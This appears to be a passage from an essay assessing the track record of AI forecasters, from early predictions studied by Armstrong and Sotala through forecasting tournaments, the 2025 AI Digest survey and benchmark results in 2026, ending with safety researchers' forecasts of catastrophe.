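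Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal. They judged the proposal wildly inaccurate, but thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's claims in the 1960s, had no standing in AI and was openly hostile to the people in it, but he was far closer to the truth about the decades that followed.

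Someone in the 1960s who judged forecasters by their credentials would therefore have picked the wrong side. Suspecting the founders of wanting their own project to succeed would have worked better, at least in this case. But Dreyfus was right about the kind of program people were writing at the time, so his success is a poor guide to what neural networks will do by 2042.

Ray Kurzweil is one of Robert Geraci's two main examples of Apocalyptic AI, yet his near-term predictions did better than those in the sober Dartmouth proposal. Armstrong and his colleagues asked volunteers to check the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the results were surprisingly good. However, Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, which Armstrong's team thought cast some doubt on his later predictions.

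### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous predictions are famous partly because they failed, so a fair test needs a larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. For *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He attributed 62 to experts, such as AI researchers and software developers, and 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs.

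The experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala argued that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training probably didn't produce those conclusions. The experts' predictions also resembled those of non-experts. 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made their predictions. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern.

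A popular explanation for why forecasts cluster around twenty years is that this is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away that the forecast won't be proved wrong before the researcher retires. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all said "twenty years", they were not responding to the evidence, and a reader would be right to give their answers little weight. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering only weak evidence for this explanation, since about two-thirds of the experts chose some other distance.

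Their stronger claim, that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from failed ones, is about how far ahead people predicted, not how accurate they were. Eighty of the 95 predicted dates had not yet passed, so nobody could score them. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so any prediction that had come due by then had to be a failure. Someone who correctly predicts human-level AI in twenty years will give the same time frame as earlier forecasters who said twenty years and were wrong.

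Armstrong and Sotala also explained why they expected experts to do badly. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do best when they perform the same task often, can break it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. AI researchers predicting human-level AI have almost none of these advantages, whatever their background. This is a good reason to put wide margins around all their dates, but it doesn't suggest that one kind of researcher does worse than another.

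They suggested that when a forecaster lacks relevant expertise, readers judge the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. A reader who can't do that can ask whether the argument would seem more or less convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. They did not extend this advice to experts, because readers often have to rely on an expert's judgement to fill gaps in the argument.

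The paper came from the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which existed because its founders expected powerful AI. The paper told readers to be much less certain about all such predictions, although a critic would expect the institute to favor them.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from dying. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, whose remarks had suggested it. Stated this way, the suspicion of wishful thinking can be tested.

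Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. They subtracted the predictor's expected year of death from the predicted year for AI. If the law were true, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero, so they rejected the law.

This rules out Kelly's version, but not a looser one. Someone who hopes that machines will save them from death should be happy with any date before they die, so a 35-year-old could be as happy to predict AI in 20 years as in 45. Researchers most often predict that AI will arrive in 16 to 25 years, which is within the remaining lifetime of most people of working age. The 55 predictions can't show whether people choose that range out of hope or habit.

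In each of the three surveys of machine-learning researchers, length of career did not predict when respondents expected HLMI. If people fitted their dates to their own lifespans, those with long careers should expect it sooner than those just starting out. Wishful thinking about death may influence some individuals, but this limited evidence shows little sign of it across the profession.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

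In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and many nearer-term events. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups.

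Across all 38 questions, the specialists forecasting in their own fields did almost exactly as well as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. A separate sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. So forecasting practice or subject knowledge seems to help, but on this evidence it doesn't much matter which a person has.

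The AI questions came out differently. This table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
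| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists assigned two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcome. Critics who think working on AI makes people overrate it would have expected the opposite.

The same tournament's results on climate technology give those critics some support. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

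The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both climate technology and AI, which may well be a bias. This optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology but more accurate on AI. Correcting for it in 2022 would have improved the hydrogen forecast and worsened the Mathematical Olympiad forecast.

There is little evidence here. The four AI results are closer to one test than four, because if language models improve faster than people expect, all four forecasts will be too low.

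The individual participants, whether specialists or superforecasters, did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

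### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey about AI progress in 2025 were much closer to the community that critics have in mind. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, 421 people responded. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the large surveys, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

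If membership of this circle distorts people's judgement, their forecasts for a single year should have been too high.

| Question | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
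| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on one other benchmark and too low on two others. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks in the table, because most people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%.

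Their largest errors were about revenue. Many of them expected the companies' revenue to double or triple in the year, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew nearly fivefold. People who had simply absorbed the industry's hype would be unlikely to underestimate its revenue by so much. They also underestimated one of the dangers they worried about. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

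Only the error in forecasting public concern looks like an effect of the forecasters' background. They read about AI every day, and they expected many more Americans to be worried about it than were. Some thought that job losses and safety fears would push the share above 5%.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in which AI rapidly and possibly catastrophically takes over AI research, reports its own staff's results in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Out of 413 ranked forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three did worst on a question where they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

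That is a fair example of biased people forecasting well. It calls for some caution, because the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, and their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how to settle the questions. But most of the outcomes were published numbers, which limited his room to favour anybody.

A tie between forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late is also less informative than it sounds. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who had a median date for AGI of around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. Erdil can expect the same scores as Lifland and still think that a machine with those scores is a long way from doing most people's jobs. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts from both camps can't settle that disagreement.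 The AI Futures Project was right to include the word "naively" when it noted that the results would put the world on course for HLMI in 2030.

The survey also had no control group of people who think AI is overrated, so it can't show that the worried community forecasts better than its critics. It shows only that the community wasn't badly wrong in the direction its critics expected.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

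In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and six were then unsolved. That round had responses from 277 experts (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Murphy and colleagues reported a median forecast of 60%. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter put the chance at about 81% and the most sceptical quarter at 30%.

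On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, and the proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

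There is little doubt that AI at least substantially helped. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he pointed the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize, whose rules date from before AI could do such things, but its decision does not change what the panel was asked.

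The sceptical quarter did worse here than the optimists, who gave the event 2.7 times as much probability, though one outcome doesn't refute the sceptics' forecast of 30%. Neither group can have expected a solution so soon. If people had spread their probability evenly over the years to 2040, the sceptics would have given roughly 2% to a solution by November 2026, and the optimists roughly 6%. Bazir reports a panel figure of 20% for a solution by 2030, which fits that pattern.

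Members of the forecasting site Metaculus had answered a different question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). About a year before the proof, the forecast stood at 38%, with 230 people forecasting.

Mathematicians were surprised too. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford had thought he would never see in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can date, because it needed a new insight and not just more work. They added that its age suggested it probably wouldn't be solved soon, and it remained unproved for another fourteen years.

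The panel's software forecasts went out of date faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted as the time a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

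METR has since had trouble measuring AI progress on its own scale. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test set has too few long tasks. These measurements are for tasks a model completes half the time, a looser standard than the panel's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new tests with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

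In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports estimates that extend METR's 80% measure to newer models using their scores on other benchmarks. His figures imply nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models, about two and a half times what the experts expected for the end of December. These estimates are extrapolations, but all three groups almost certainly forecast too low, despite their different training.

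People in the AI safety community made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. The past trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added a few in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

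Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he had seen good arguments for a very fast year, in which models might reach eight-hour tasks by August. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been only somewhat quicker than before, with task length doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI. Greenblatt's background was the same in both years, so it can't explain why his errors went in opposite directions.

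### Benchmarks and ordinary work

All these forecasts look much less conservative when compared with figures for real work. Naam collected data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own researchers use AI. Models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, which had models completing tasks of several months by now, overstated the real figure more than a hundredfold.

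This is slightly unfair to *AI 2027*, which predicted results on METR's kind of scale, and whose writers said that real work would lag behind those results. But the scenario was too fast on its own scale as well, since Benjamin Todd's recent estimate for the best models is 30 to 40 hours. Mowshowitz thinks the world is several months ahead of the scenario on the speed-up of research. But this is disputable, because Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of that speed-up.

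Performance on real work is also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate depends heavily on the task, and agents succeeded far more often at monitoring a training run than at launching one. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest overall benchmark scores, on samples of its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

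METR found the same unevenness when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Those outcomes are also the easiest for forecasting contests to score, so the contests have mostly tested people on the areas where AI has improved fastest.

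A sceptic who was wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad may therefore still be right that machines will be slow to replace managers or nurses. Being right about benchmarks also doesn't show that an enthusiast can predict AI's effect on the economy. Judging by the revenue figures, even enthusiasts can underestimate that effect, though sales to businesses are a rough guide to how much work the product is doing.

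### From short forecasts to forecasts of catastrophe

The persuasion tournament was partly meant to test whether participants' accuracy over a few years could help us decide whose forecasts about extinction to trust. Their scores on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

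The gap between short-range skill and long-range claims matters more now because some people with good records are making alarming forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting that AI systems improved by a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months.

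The magazine describes their circle as a small world, in which Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Their agreement should therefore count for less than three independent opinions. Cotra's third place in the survey is a good reason to listen to her about benchmark scores, but nobody has scored the kind of forecast she is now making.

Christiano's forecast has a short deadline, but if no disaster happens by then, that will be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a reader is evenly divided between trusting him, which would mean a 10% chance of disaster in the six months, and trusting a sceptic who puts it at 0.1%. (Both numbers are invented, since Christiano gave none.) Six months without a disaster has a probability of 90% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so the reader's trust in Christiano should fall from 50% to about 47%.
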